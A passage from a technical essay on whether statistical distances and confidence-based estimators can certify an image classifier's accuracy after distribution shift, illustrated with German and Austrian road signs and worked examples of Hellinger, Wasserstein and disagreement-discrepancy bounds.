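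A more natural failure, as with XOR, comes from the way features combine. Suppose two features each have a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The true class is "positive" if their product is above zero and "negative" otherwise. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is correct when the two features have the same sign, so its accuracy is ½ + arcsin(0.9)/π, or about 0.856. If the correlation changes to −0.9, its accuracy falls to about 0.144.

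Each feature is individually standard normal before and after the flip, so the flip does not change any per-feature distance. SafeML's grouping by predicted class does not help, because the classifier puts all inputs into the "positive" group both times. The distance between that group and the stored ECDFs is the same at 14% accuracy as at 86%.

The labelling rule never changed in this example, so the shift is a covariate shift, and a distance between whole inputs would have been enough. The total variation distance between the two normal distributions is 0.713, and the event that separates them most is "the product is above zero". The bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.856 − 0.713, or about 0.144, which is the true accuracy. The unlabelled data contained everything the analyst needed, but comparing one feature at a time discarded it. This matters a great deal for pictures of signs,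 because a single pixel's brightness hardly ever identifies a sign.

### One set of pictures, two accuracies

Proposition 1 of Garg and colleagues limits what any method, including one more sophisticated than a distance, can determine about accuracy from unlabelled field data. It supposes that the analyst knows the complete joint distribution behind the reference data and the complete distribution of the field inputs, which is more than any real analyst knows. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in the field is identifiable if and only if these two distributions leave exactly one possibility for q(y|x), the label probabilities in the field.

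Anyone who knows q(x) and q(y|x) can calculate a classifier's accuracy. Conversely, determining the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier requires knowing q(y|x) for the pictures that occur in the field. To see why, suppose that there are two classes, 0 and 1, and that two versions of the label probabilities, A and B, remain possible and differ on some of these pictures. Suppose also that a classifier answers 0 wherever class 1 is more probable in A than in B, and 1 wherever it is less probable. On all the pictures where the versions differ, the classifier is wrong more often if A is true. It therefore has two possible error rates, and the analyst cannot tell which is correct because the data are the same in both cases. Determining the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is thus as hard as determining the best possible classifier for the field, and an analyst who could do that would have little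 need for the original classifier.

It follows (Corollary 1) that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement and two classes. Suppose, for example, that the classes are equally common in the reference data, with class 0 normally distributed around −1 and class 1 around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the field, the curve around −1 contributes 90% of the measurements and the curve around 1 contributes 10%. This could be label shift, with 90% of cases now belonging to class 0. It could also be covariate shift, in which low measurements have become more common but each measurement still has the same chance of belonging to class 1.

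A classifier that always answers "class 1" has an accuracy of 0.50 on the reference data. In the field, its accuracy is 0.10 under label shift and about 0.28 under covariate shift, but the unlabelled measurements are identical in both cases. The total variation distance between the reference and field inputs is 0.27. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would subtract this distance from 0.50 and guarantee an accuracy of at least 0.23, which is 13 percentage points too high under label shift.

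The paper overstates the example slightly. Because of a sign error in its proof, it concludes that the two error rates differ for every classifier. But with these numbers, a classifier with its threshold midway between the classes is wrong about 16% of the time under either kind of shift. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier with two possible accuracies. However, since the result is about arbitrary classifiers, knowing something about a particular classifier may help.

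With the right assumption about the shift, an analyst can calculate the classifier's accuracy, apart from sampling error, without using a distance. Under covariate shift, the reweighting described earlier gives the exact accuracy if its condition holds and the two input distributions are known. Under label shift, the analyst can work out the new class frequencies from unlabelled inputs and then reweight by class, provided that no class's input distribution is a combination of the others'. However, a certifier has to accept, without labels, that the shift is of the assumed kind.

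Garg and colleagues also describe a looser version of covariate shift that seems to fit the Austrian signs. Suppose the label depends only on some summary of the picture, such as "a truck with a trailer, in a red ring". If the summary keeps its meaning and every summary in the field also occurs in the reference data, the analyst can reweight summaries instead of pictures, and the new drawings would cause no difficulty. But the analyst would need a function that extracts the right summary from an Austrian picture, and a manufacturer with such a function would already have solved the recognition problem.

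### Hellinger bounds for any classifier

Engineers may be willing to assume that the shift is small without saying what kind it is. From this assumption, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. It uses the classifier's error rate on labelled reference data and a limit on the *Hellinger distance* between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in the reference and field data. The square of this distance is 1 minus the overlap, ∫ √(pq), which is the integral in the Bhattacharyya bound from which SafeML's derivation begins. Here the overlap leads to a valid statement about accuracy because the distributions being compared include the labels.

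If ε is the error rate on the reference distribution and h the Hellinger distance, the result is

field error ≤ ε + 2(1 − h²)√(h²(2 − h²)) · √(ε(1 − ε)) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2ε)

The formula has a geometric meaning. The square root of a probability density behaves like an arrow of length 1, and the overlap of two distributions is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A classifier's error rate on a distribution is the squared sine of the angle between that distribution's arrow and the directions that involve no errors. An error rate of 0.02 corresponds to 8.1 degrees. A Hellinger distance of 0.10 means an overlap of 0.99, which is also an angle of 8.1 degrees. In the worst case the two angles add up to 16.2 degrees, whose squared sine is 0.078, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 0.922. The formula applies as long as the sum stays within 90 degrees.

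This guarantee is stronger than the one from the total variation bound. A Hellinger distance of 0.10 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.141, for which the basic bound would guarantee an accuracy of only 0.839. The improvement comes from taking into account that the classifier was rarely wrong to begin with.

The worst case behind the 0.078 is also rather ordinary. The pictures the classifier already gets wrong only have to become about four times as common, without any new kind of picture appearing. This could happen if a sign classifier that struggles with truck-and-trailer signs were used in a region with many of them.

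To test the bound under label shift, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies of an image dataset and a set of restaurant and business reviews. The observed errors stayed within the bound by a clear margin. The village example has a similar gap between the formula's error limit of about 23% and the true error of 4.6%.

Their test under covariate shift used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red. They swapped the colours in the test set, so that a classifier that relied on colour would fail there, and then mixed the two sets in various proportions. The bound was tight this time. To see why, suppose a classifier makes no errors on the original digits and gets all the swapped ones wrong. If a tenth of the digits come from the swapped set, the Hellinger distance is about 0.23 and the formula limits the error to 10%, which is the classifier's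 actual error rate.

In both tests the researchers knew the distance because they had created the shift themselves. A manufacturer with unlabelled Austrian pictures does not know it. If the shift is a covariate shift, the joint distance equals the distance between the inputs, which the manufacturer could in principle estimate from the pictures. But Weber and colleagues describe estimating this distance from realistic data as "largely an open problem". Comparing the samples directly is not enough, because any continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite sample.

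The certificate thus has the form "if the operation stays within a distance of 0.10, the error stays below 7.8%". The proof covers this conditional statement, but not the claim that Austria lies within 0.10. Without labels, the certifier has to take that claim on trust. An estimate from unlabelled pictures could support it, but only if the certifier also accepts that the correct label for any given picture has not changed.

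### Wasserstein bounds for smoothed classifiers

Total variation and Hellinger distances both reach their maximum when no field picture could have occurred in the reference data, even if the field and reference pictures look nearly alike. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how much the pictures differ. For whole pictures, this distance is the smallest average change per picture that turns the reference distribution into the field distribution.

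A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that an ordinary classifier stays accurate. In the brightness-band example, moving every picture by 0.01 reduced accuracy from 1 to 0, and with narrower bands an even smaller move would do the same. Kumar and colleagues solve this by randomly altering the picture before each classification, for example by shifting its colour balance, and giving the classifier only the altered version. Their guarantee covers this randomised, or *smoothed*, model and not the original one.

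The proof applies the total variation bound to the noise:

1. Take two pictures with the same label, a distance t apart. Random changes turn each of them into a whole distribution of pictures. If t is small compared with the noise, the two distributions largely overlap.
2. The chance of a correct answer therefore differs between the two pictures by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. Let ψ(t) be an upper limit on it.
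3. Pair the reference cases with the field cases so that the average distance within a pair is at most ε, the Wasserstein distance.
4. Choose ψ to be concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. The average of ψ(t) over all pairs is then at most ψ(ε), so the smoothed model's accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε).

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. If the Wasserstein distance is a quarter of σ, the loss of accuracy is at most about 0.10, so a smoothed model with an accuracy of 0.98 would still have an accuracy of at least 0.88. More noise reduces the maximum loss, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise and can lower the starting accuracy.

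Kumar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with changes in colour balance, hue, brightness and saturation. One form of smoothing keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and discards the other two. It gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, presumably because the balance between the channels no longer affects the classifier's input.

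The distance is infinite between two cases with different labels, so the certificate assumes that changing a picture never changes its correct label. The distance is also infinite if no transformation of the declared kind turns one picture into the other. An Austrian pictogram is not a recoloured German one, so a certificate for colour shifts does not cover a classifier moved from Germany to Austria. Kumar and colleagues also leave weather to future work. The method suits a camera whose colours drift with age much better than it suits a change of country.

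The manufacturer also cannot simply measure ε. Two collections of real photographs practically never contain a pair that differs only in colour balance, so a distance computed from them would be infinite. An engineer has to set the limit from other knowledge, such as the camera's specifications. SafeML's per-pixel Wasserstein distance is not a substitute, because it can stay at zero while whole pictures change. Without labels, the certifier would have to accept that the field images show scenes like those in the reference set under the declared transformation, that the transformation leaves their correct labels unchanged, and that the average change is at most ε.

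### Training a critic

The guarantees described so far allow for the worst shift within some distance. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead consider how badly one classifier could plausibly do on the field pictures actually received. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to give the same answers as the first on the reference pictures and different answers on the field pictures. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the share of field pictures on which the two differ, minus the share of reference pictures on which they differ.

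To see why this bears on accuracy, replace the critic's answers with the correct labels. The discrepancy then becomes the classifier's error in the field minus its error on the reference data, so

field error = reference error + discrepancy with the correct labels

This is true by definition, but nobody can compute the last term without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg put the critic's discrepancy in its place and assume that it is at least as large. If n is the number of reference samples, m the number of field samples and δ the accepted probability of an unlucky sample, they obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

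field error ≤ measured reference error + measured discrepancy + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of the reference pictures, and the critic differs from it on 2% of the reference pictures and 12% of the field pictures, so the discrepancy is 0.10. With 5,000 samples from each side and δ = 0.01, the last term is √(25,000 × 4.605 / 50,000,000), or about 0.048. The field error is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.048, or about 0.20, so the accuracy is at least 80%.

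The bound's usefulness depends on what the critic is allowed to do. An unrestricted critic could learn to recognise Austrian pictures and give a different answer from the network on all of them. The discrepancy would then be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only critics that apply a linear rule to the network's learned features or to its final class scores. This usually gives a useful bound, but a critic that is too simple can miss the real loss of accuracy.

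In the flipped-correlation example, a critic that can only divide the plane of the two features with one straight line reaches a discrepancy of at most about 0.304. This gives an error bound of 0.144 + 0.304, or about 0.45, but the true error after the flip is 0.856. A critic that could use the product of the features would reach 0.713, and the bound would then equal the true error.

The method builds on bounds that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006 and 2010. Their *H-divergence* measures how well a class H of simple classifiers can tell reference inputs from field inputs. A later version, the *HΔH-divergence*, measures the largest change, between reference and field inputs, in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. Searching over all pairs is often infeasible, and the resulting bound covers even classifiers that nobody would deploy in a car. Rosenfeld and Garg fix one member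 of the pair, the classifier in use, and search only for the other, called the critic. In their example with circles and squares, a straight line separates all the field points from the reference points. Both older divergences are at their maximum, so the bounds guarantee nothing, while the change in disagreement with a linear critic reaches only about 0.5. The 2010 bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves on both distributions, and computing it requires field labels.

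To use the bound, a certifier has to accept that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the real rise in error. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, sampling error aside, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. A certifier who doubts that the error stays below 20% therefore gets no separate assumption to check.

They argue for accepting it anyway because the correct labels are not chosen to make the classifier fail, whereas the critic is trained to do exactly that. If every simple labelling rule that fits the reference data would give the classifier a low error in the field, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated. They add that a worst-case labelling would produce a test accuracy of exactly 0%, and suggest that this does not happen in practice. This is a fair point for whole datasets but less reassuring for a single class,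 since the German-trained networks recognised only 1.13% of the Austrian truck-and-trailer signs.

The other support for the bound is empirical. Across 11 image benchmarks, it held in about 99% of the ordinary cases when the critic used the class scores, and in all of them when the critic used the full features, though the bound was then much looser. This record justifies trusting the bound on the next shift to the extent that the shift resembles the benchmarks, and the certifier would again have to judge that resemblance without labels.

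Rosenfeld and Garg also identify a training method that undermines the assumption. In *domain-adversarial* training, engineers use unlabelled field pictures to make the network's features look the same for both sources. A critic with discrepancy Δ could tell the sources apart with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so training that makes them indistinguishable also lowers Δ. The bound then shrinks whether or not the classifier makes fewer mistakes, and with critics on class scores it held in only 75% of such cases. Any other distance computed from those features may shrink for the same reason. A certifier who receives a small distance should therefore check whether engineers trained the network to make it small.

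In the motorway sign example, even a perfect critic cannot detect that a change in the law has changed the correct labels. If the reference and field pictures have the same distribution, every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on both, so every discrepancy is zero. The bound assumes that both distributions share one labelling rule, which is no longer true after the law changes.

### A flaw in the critic's training

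The way researchers trained critics also had a problem that stayed hidden until December 2025. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, but the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, so researchers maximise a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that two existing substitutes, one from Rosenfeld and Garg and the other from a test for harmful shifts by Ginsberg and colleagues, are *inconsistent* for more than two classes, though not for two. This means that even with unlimited data and a critic that can be any function, perfect training on the substitute may leave the real discrepancy below its maximum.

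To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should differ from the classifier on every kind of picture that is more common in the field than in the reference data. The proof shows that, with Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute and K classes, the best critic differs on a kind of picture only if that kind's frequency in the reference data is less than K/(2K − 2) times its frequency in the field. For the 43 German signs, that factor is 0.51, so the critic misses every kind that is more common in the field but less than about 1.95 times as common.

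Suppose a classifier always gets one kind of picture wrong and everything else right. If this kind makes up 10% of the reference data and 15% of the field data, the error rises from 10% to 15%. The ideal critic differs from the classifier only on these pictures, which gives a discrepancy of 0.05 and a correct limit of 15%. But the ratio of reference to field frequency is 0.67, above the threshold of 0.51, so the trained critic agrees with the classifier everywhere. Its discrepancy is zero, which gives a tighter but false limit of 10%, sampling error aside.

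Marchant and colleagues replaced the part of the objective that rewards disagreement. Their substitute penalises the critic only for the probability it assigns to the classifier's answer, however it distributes the rest, and they prove that it is consistent for any number of classes. They repeated the earlier experiments with 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new substitute found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. When they altered half of the field pictures to widen the gap between the bound and the true error, it beat both older substitutes every time. In a separate test on heart-disease records with five classes, using it to detect harmful shifts from only ten patients raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.82 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

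A larger discrepancy raises the upper bound on error, so the improvement makes the guarantee weaker but more trustworthy. The guarantee can still fail. The consistency proof covers critics that can be any function, while the critics in the error-bound experiments were linear layers on top of a fixed network. Marchant and colleagues also found that the bound still failed more often than it should when they set the permitted failure probability low. Rosenfeld and Garg had seen no such excess, but they left domain-adversarial models out of that comparison, which may explain the difference. The excess matters for certification because certifiers are likely to want a low failure probability.

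## How estimated accuracy compares with measured accuracy

No method of estimating accuracy can work for every shift, but one might still work for ordinary classifiers under common shifts. Testing this requires labelled data collected after a real change of conditions. Researchers estimate the accuracy from the inputs alone, then measure it using the labels, and the difference is the estimation error. The 2020 SafeML experiments split single datasets at random, so they could not provide this test, but several other groups have run it.

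### Learning the link from altered pictures

The most encouraging results for distance come from Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* They learn from examples how much accuracy a given classifier loses at each distance, rather than deriving a formula. This takes hundreds of labelled datasets at different distances from the training data, and since hardly any exist, they make their own. They start from labelled pictures of the same kind as the training data, replace the backgrounds with patches of other photographs, and apply three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The objects keep their labels, so they can easily measure the classifier's accuracy on each altered dataset. They make 3,000 such datasets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of photographs showing 12 kinds of object.

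They measure how far each one has moved by its *Fréchet distance* from the training data. Before a neural network chooses a class, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features. For each dataset, Deng and Zheng compute the mean μ of these features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance between two datasets is

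‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If the mean moves from 1 to 3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

Because the formula includes covariances, it can detect changes in how features vary together, which SafeML misses because it compares one feature at a time. In the earlier example, where the correlation between two features flips from 0.9 to −0.9, the Fréchet distance is 2.26. It is also 2.26 when the correlation flips the other way and accuracy rises from 14% to 86%, so the distance alone can't show whether a classifier has become better or worse.

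On the altered datasets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91, which means that accuracy was nearly always lower on the more distant ones. Deng and Zheng then trained two estimators. One is a straight line from distance to accuracy. The other is a small neural network that also receives the feature means and a summary of the covariances. They tested both on five real datasets, two of digits and three of photographs (all figures are percentages):

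| Test set | Measured accuracy | Estimate from distance alone | Estimate from distance and feature statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The neural network's estimates have no error much above four points. However, a certifier who required 90% accuracy on photographs and relied on these estimates would pass the classifier on ImageNet, where its accuracy is too low, and fail it on Caltech, where its accuracy is high enough. The straight line's estimates are much less accurate overall, but a certifier who used them would make only one mistake, failing the classifier on Caltech, which is safer than passing it on ImageNet.

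Caltech's photographs are easy to classify because they show prominent objects against simple backgrounds. But the training data contain cluttered scenes, so the Fréchet distance between the two sets is large. Deng and Zheng suggest that the neural network learned from the altered datasets to disregard a large distance when the backgrounds are simple. If so, its success came partly from disregarding the distance in such cases.

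The method assumes that the alterations to the pictures resemble the changes that occur in the field. If they don't, it still returns an accuracy estimate, with no sign that anything is wrong. Deng and Zheng give the example of a test set with entirely different classes. Similarly, rotating and darkening German pictograms would never produce an Austrian one. A manufacturer that has the Austrian pictograms can instead insert them into photographs, as Maletzky and his co-authors did, and measure accuracy on those images directly.

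### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

All the datasets behind the correlation of −0.91 were artificial. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether a relationship learned from artificial shifts carries over to natural ones. They used 12 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each classifier and each measure of shift, they fitted a straight line to the loss of accuracy under one group of artificial corruptions, which included noise, fog, snow and JPEG compression. They then used the line to predict accuracy on three kinds of data it had not been fitted to:

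- a second group of corruptions, about half of them forms of blur
- six natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions
- ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen to make ImageNet classifiers fail

Besides the Fréchet distance, they tried the *maximum mean discrepancy*. In general, this is the largest difference between a function's average values on two datasets, for any function in a chosen family. The version used here is the distance between the two datasets' mean feature vectors, which would be 2 in the one-feature example. Another measure, the A-proxy, is a practical version of the H-divergence, which rises as the two datasets become easier to tell apart.

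They compared these distances with two measures based on the classifier's *confidence*, the probability that it assigns to the class it chooses. The simpler measure estimates accuracy as the average confidence on the new data. The other, the *difference of confidences*, is the drop in average confidence between the reference data and the new data. Suppose average confidence falls from 90% to 78% and the accuracy on the reference data was 85%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 78%. The difference of confidences gives 73%, which is 85% minus the 12-point drop, and a fitted line can refine this estimate.

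The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the classifiers:

| Estimate based on | Second group of corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences, with fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
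| A-proxy | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |

On the second group of corruptions, the Fréchet distance tied for the lowest error. An engineer who tested only on corruptions would have concluded that it worked, and the test would have looked strict because the line relating distance to accuracy had been fitted to other corruptions. On natural shifts, its error almost tripled, and it did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. The A-proxy did worse on natural shifts than assuming that accuracy had not changed. Its average error on ImageNet-A exceeds 100 points, which is possible only because a straight line can return accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

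Artificial corruptions are an easy test for a distance measure. Stronger blur, for example, moves pictures further from the originals and also makes them harder to recognise, so almost any distance measure will track accuracy. A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph in another way, and the same distance can come with a quite different loss of accuracy. Success on corrupted pictures of German signs would therefore give a certifier little reason to trust an accuracy estimate for Austrian signs.

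On the natural shifts, the A-proxy correlated more strongly with the loss of accuracy than the Fréchet distance or the maximum mean discrepancy did, yet it gave the worst estimates of accuracy. The correlation measures how well a straight line can fit the natural shifts, but an engineer without field labels can't find that line and has to use the one fitted to the corruptions. The correlations between distance and accuracy reported in SafeML studies have the same limitation.

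The difference of confidences also had weaknesses. It predicted accuracy better than average confidence did for every classifier except one trained to withstand corruptions. Guillory and colleagues suspect that corruptions are a poor basis for fitting the line in such cases. This matters because training on corrupted pictures is a common way of making a classifier more robust. When they instead used natural shifts to predict accuracy under corruptions, the Fréchet distance had errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points on the two groups, while the difference of confidences had larger errors of 7.0 and 9.6. On ImageNet-A, fitting the line to natural shifts reduced the error of the difference of confidences only from 38.9 to 29.3 points.

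### Counting confident answers

An even simpler approach is to use the share of pictures on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold as the estimate of accuracy. Deng and Zheng tried this as a baseline. With a threshold of 0.7, it estimated accuracy better than their neural network did on the three sets of photographs, but its estimate for the digits was off by about 18 points. A threshold of 0.9 made both results worse. They saw no way to choose the threshold without field labels.

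Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence*, uses the reference data to choose the confidence threshold. Suppose a sign classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 German pictures kept out of training. The engineers set the threshold so that exactly 50 pictures fall below it, the same number that the classifier got wrong. They don't have to be the same pictures. If 180 of 1,000 Austrian pictures fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy in Austria is 82%.

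The method estimated accuracy very well on many benchmarks. In their main comparison, Garg and colleagues grouped the shifts by dataset and type. Outside the BREEDS datasets, the average error was between 0.8 and 4.9 points in 11 of 12 groups and 7.1 in the twelfth, a collection of online comments. On natural shifts of ImageNet it was 0.8 points, against 5.8 for the difference of confidences without a fitted line. In Guillory and colleagues' comparison, every estimate based on the distance between inputs had a much larger error on natural shifts, though the two studies used different classifiers and test sets.

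BREEDS is the closest of these benchmarks to the border crossing. It keeps the same classes but tests on kinds of object that were absent from training, as if a classifier trained on some breeds of dog were tested on others. An Austrian pictogram is likewise a new member of a familiar class. On these new kinds, the average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset. The difference of confidences was off by 21 to 29 points.

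Garg and colleagues also tried to improve the difference of confidences by fitting a line, as Guillory's team had done. They fitted the line to shifts that contained only familiar kinds, then applied it to shifts that included new kinds. On one dataset this reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but average thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without a fitted line. The fitted line did not transfer well because the relationship between confidence and accuracy was different for the new kinds.

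The theory behind the method covers only a simple artificial problem, in which the classifier relies partly on a feature that determines the class and partly on one that only tends to occur with that class, as the background of an image might. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate stays correct when the second feature becomes a better or worse guide to the class. The method overestimates accuracy if the first feature's values move closer to the boundary between the classes.

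### Errors in the unsafe direction

Mean absolute error does not distinguish overestimates of accuracy, which are dangerous, from underestimates. Guillory and colleagues found that confidence-based estimates were too high for nearly all the natural shifts, and that errors tended to grow with the true loss of accuracy.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested four estimation methods on the benchmarks they used for their disagreement bound: average confidence, difference of confidences, average thresholded confidence, and *confidence optimal transport*, which applies a Wasserstein distance to the classifier's output probabilities instead of its inputs. All four usually overstated the accuracy, and the overstatement grew as the true accuracy fell. For classifiers trained without the domain-adversarial methods described earlier, average thresholded confidence had the smallest average error, 6.7 points, but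 its estimate was safe (no higher than the true accuracy) in only 30% of cases. Confidence optimal transport had an average error of 6.9 points and was safe in 26% of cases, while average confidence had an average error of 10.6 points and was safe in 12%.

For comparison, an estimator equally likely to err in either direction would be safe about half the time. The disagreement bound almost always held in these cases, but it was 15 points away from the true accuracy on average.

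The pattern probably arises because a network's confidence usually falls less than its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Methods that rely on confidence then underestimate the loss of accuracy, and the underestimate can be largest when accuracy has collapsed. An obvious remedy is to subtract a safety margin from every estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg chose a margin, or a scaling factor, using all but one of the datasets and applied it to the remaining one. The adjusted estimates came fairly close to the intended share of safe cases but did not reach it, and their average errors became larger than that of the bound.

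A useless estimator can also have a small average error. Suppose a sign classifier is right 96% of the time in 19 regions and 60% of the time in a twentieth. An estimator that always outputs 96%, without using the pictures, has a mean absolute error of only 1.8 points, which is better than almost every result in this section. But it would approve the classifier in the twentieth region, where a certifier needed a warning. A more useful figure would be the share of unacceptable conditions that the estimator wrongly approves. To measure that, a study has to include enough conditions in which the classifier fails, and current estimators are least reliable in those conditions.

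### Estimators from 2025

More recent methods use more of the information in the classifier's outputs. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw class scores, which a network normally converts into probabilities. The conversion discards information, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the scores from labelled reference data. An anchor raises the estimated chance that a nearby answer is correct if the classifier is usually right in that region, and lowers it if mistakes are frequent there. If a new picture's scores are far from every anchor, the classifier is assumed to be guessing. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances over all the field data.

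ALSA's main advantage is that its average error never exceeded 10 points on any image or text dataset, while each of the older methods exceeded 10 points on at least one. On Office-31, where a network trained on pictures from one source had to classify pictures from others, ALSA's average error was 7.8 points, compared with 11.4 for confidence optimal transport and 41.6 for average thresholded confidence. ALSA was less accurate than average thresholded confidence on newly collected ImageNet photographs (3.2 points against 0.75) and on two sets of corrupted pictures. On one of those sets, CIFAR-100C, its error averaged 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 7.5, so some individual estimates were much further off.

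These results also show how much the ranking of methods depends on the test. On a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, average thresholded confidence had a mean error of 25 points, compared with 9 for plain average confidence and 1.3 for ALSA. Part of ALSA's advantage may come from the choice of training data, because Liu and colleagues deliberately made the classes in several datasets unequal in size, and ALSA is meant to handle such differences. In their digit data, the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest.

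ALSA assumes that a given set of class scores is as likely to accompany a correct answer in the field as in the reference data. This is a form of the covariate-shift assumption, applied to the classifier's outputs instead of its input images. Checking it requires field labels. Liu and colleagues report that ALSA tends to overestimate accuracy under extreme corruption, when the assumption becomes doubtful. ALSA has smaller errors than the older methods, but it still shares their bias in the most dangerous conditions.

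*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures based on a classifier's outputs. Some capture only confidence, some capture only how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes, and some capture both. The best on average was the *nuclear norm*, which captures both. It is calculated from a table of predicted probabilities, with a row for each picture and a column for each class, by adding up the table's singular values, which describe how much independent variation the table contains. The sum is then rescaled so that a classifier for 43 signs scores 1 if it is completely confident and uses every class equally often. The classifier scores about 0.15 if it confidently gives the same answer to every picture, and about 0.02 if it considers all classes equally likely for every picture.

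Deng and colleagues report how closely each measure follows a straight-line relationship with accuracy, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The nuclear norm had a mean R² of 0.984 and at least 0.96 for every classifier compared. Average thresholded confidence had a mean R² of 0.891, but only 0.41 for one network on corrupted ImageNet pictures. In the plots, real datasets also lay close to the nuclear norm's line for artificial corruptions. These results are encouraging after the input distances failed in Guillory's study, but R² does not measure estimation error, and a good overall fit can include a few large misses. Fitting the line that converts a nuclear norm into an accuracy also still requires labelled datasets.

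A change in class frequencies can also lower the nuclear norm when accuracy has not changed. With two equally common classes, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 1. If one class comes to make up 90% of the pictures, the same classifier scores 0.89, although it is still perfect. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm and similar measures became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Differences of that size are normal for road signs. The nuclear norm can also be high when accuracy is zero. On a balanced sample, a classifier would score 1 if it confidently gave every sign in a class the same wrong label and used a different label for each class.

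### Distant pictures that a classifier recognises

The Caltech photographs were far from the training data but easy to classify. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger example in radar images. Real radar images are expensive to collect, so engineers often train classifiers on simulated ones. Rainey and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of target from simulated images with heavy random noise added. They then tested the networks on simulated images without the noise and on matching real images.

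For four of the networks, they also counted *outliers*. They used each network's features to measure the distance from each noisy reference image to its nearest neighbour, and found the cutoff that about 99% of these distances fell within. A new image was an outlier if its nearest reference image was further away than this cutoff.

Between 48% and 92% of the clean simulated images were outliers, depending on the network, but accuracy on them remained high. Only 16% to 32% of the real images were outliers, yet accuracy on them was lower. Predictions based on the share of outliers would therefore have wrongly put accuracy higher on the real images. The clean images were unlike the noisy training images, but they were presumably easier to recognise because they lacked the noise.

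Comparing networks gave a similar result. On real images taken from a much steeper angle, the network with the most outliers (96%) was also the most accurate of the four. That test set had only 114 images from two classes, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

The effect of the noise also shows why the distance between two sets of images isn't enough to estimate accuracy. Averaged over the classes, networks trained without noise reached an accuracy of 11% to 26% on a set of real images, while those trained with the best noise level reached 73% to 92%. The distance between the clean simulated images and the real ones is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on training. A rule that converted this distance into an accuracy would therefore give both groups of networks the same estimate.

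Rainey and colleagues conclude that outlier detection cannot replace a measure of performance. They tested one type of image and one definition of an outlier, and they did not try to estimate accuracy from the share of outliers. But a rule that rejected every outlier would have excluded about half or more of the clean images, on which the networks did well, and accepted most of the real images, on which the networks made more mistakes.

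## Sample size, representative data and rare errors

Tests on real distribution shifts show that the link between statistical distance and accuracy can be weak. The argument's other three premises, which concern estimation, representativeness and harm, can also be problems for accuracy measured on labelled data, so a fair comparison has to check both methods for them.

### 120 pictures with and without labels

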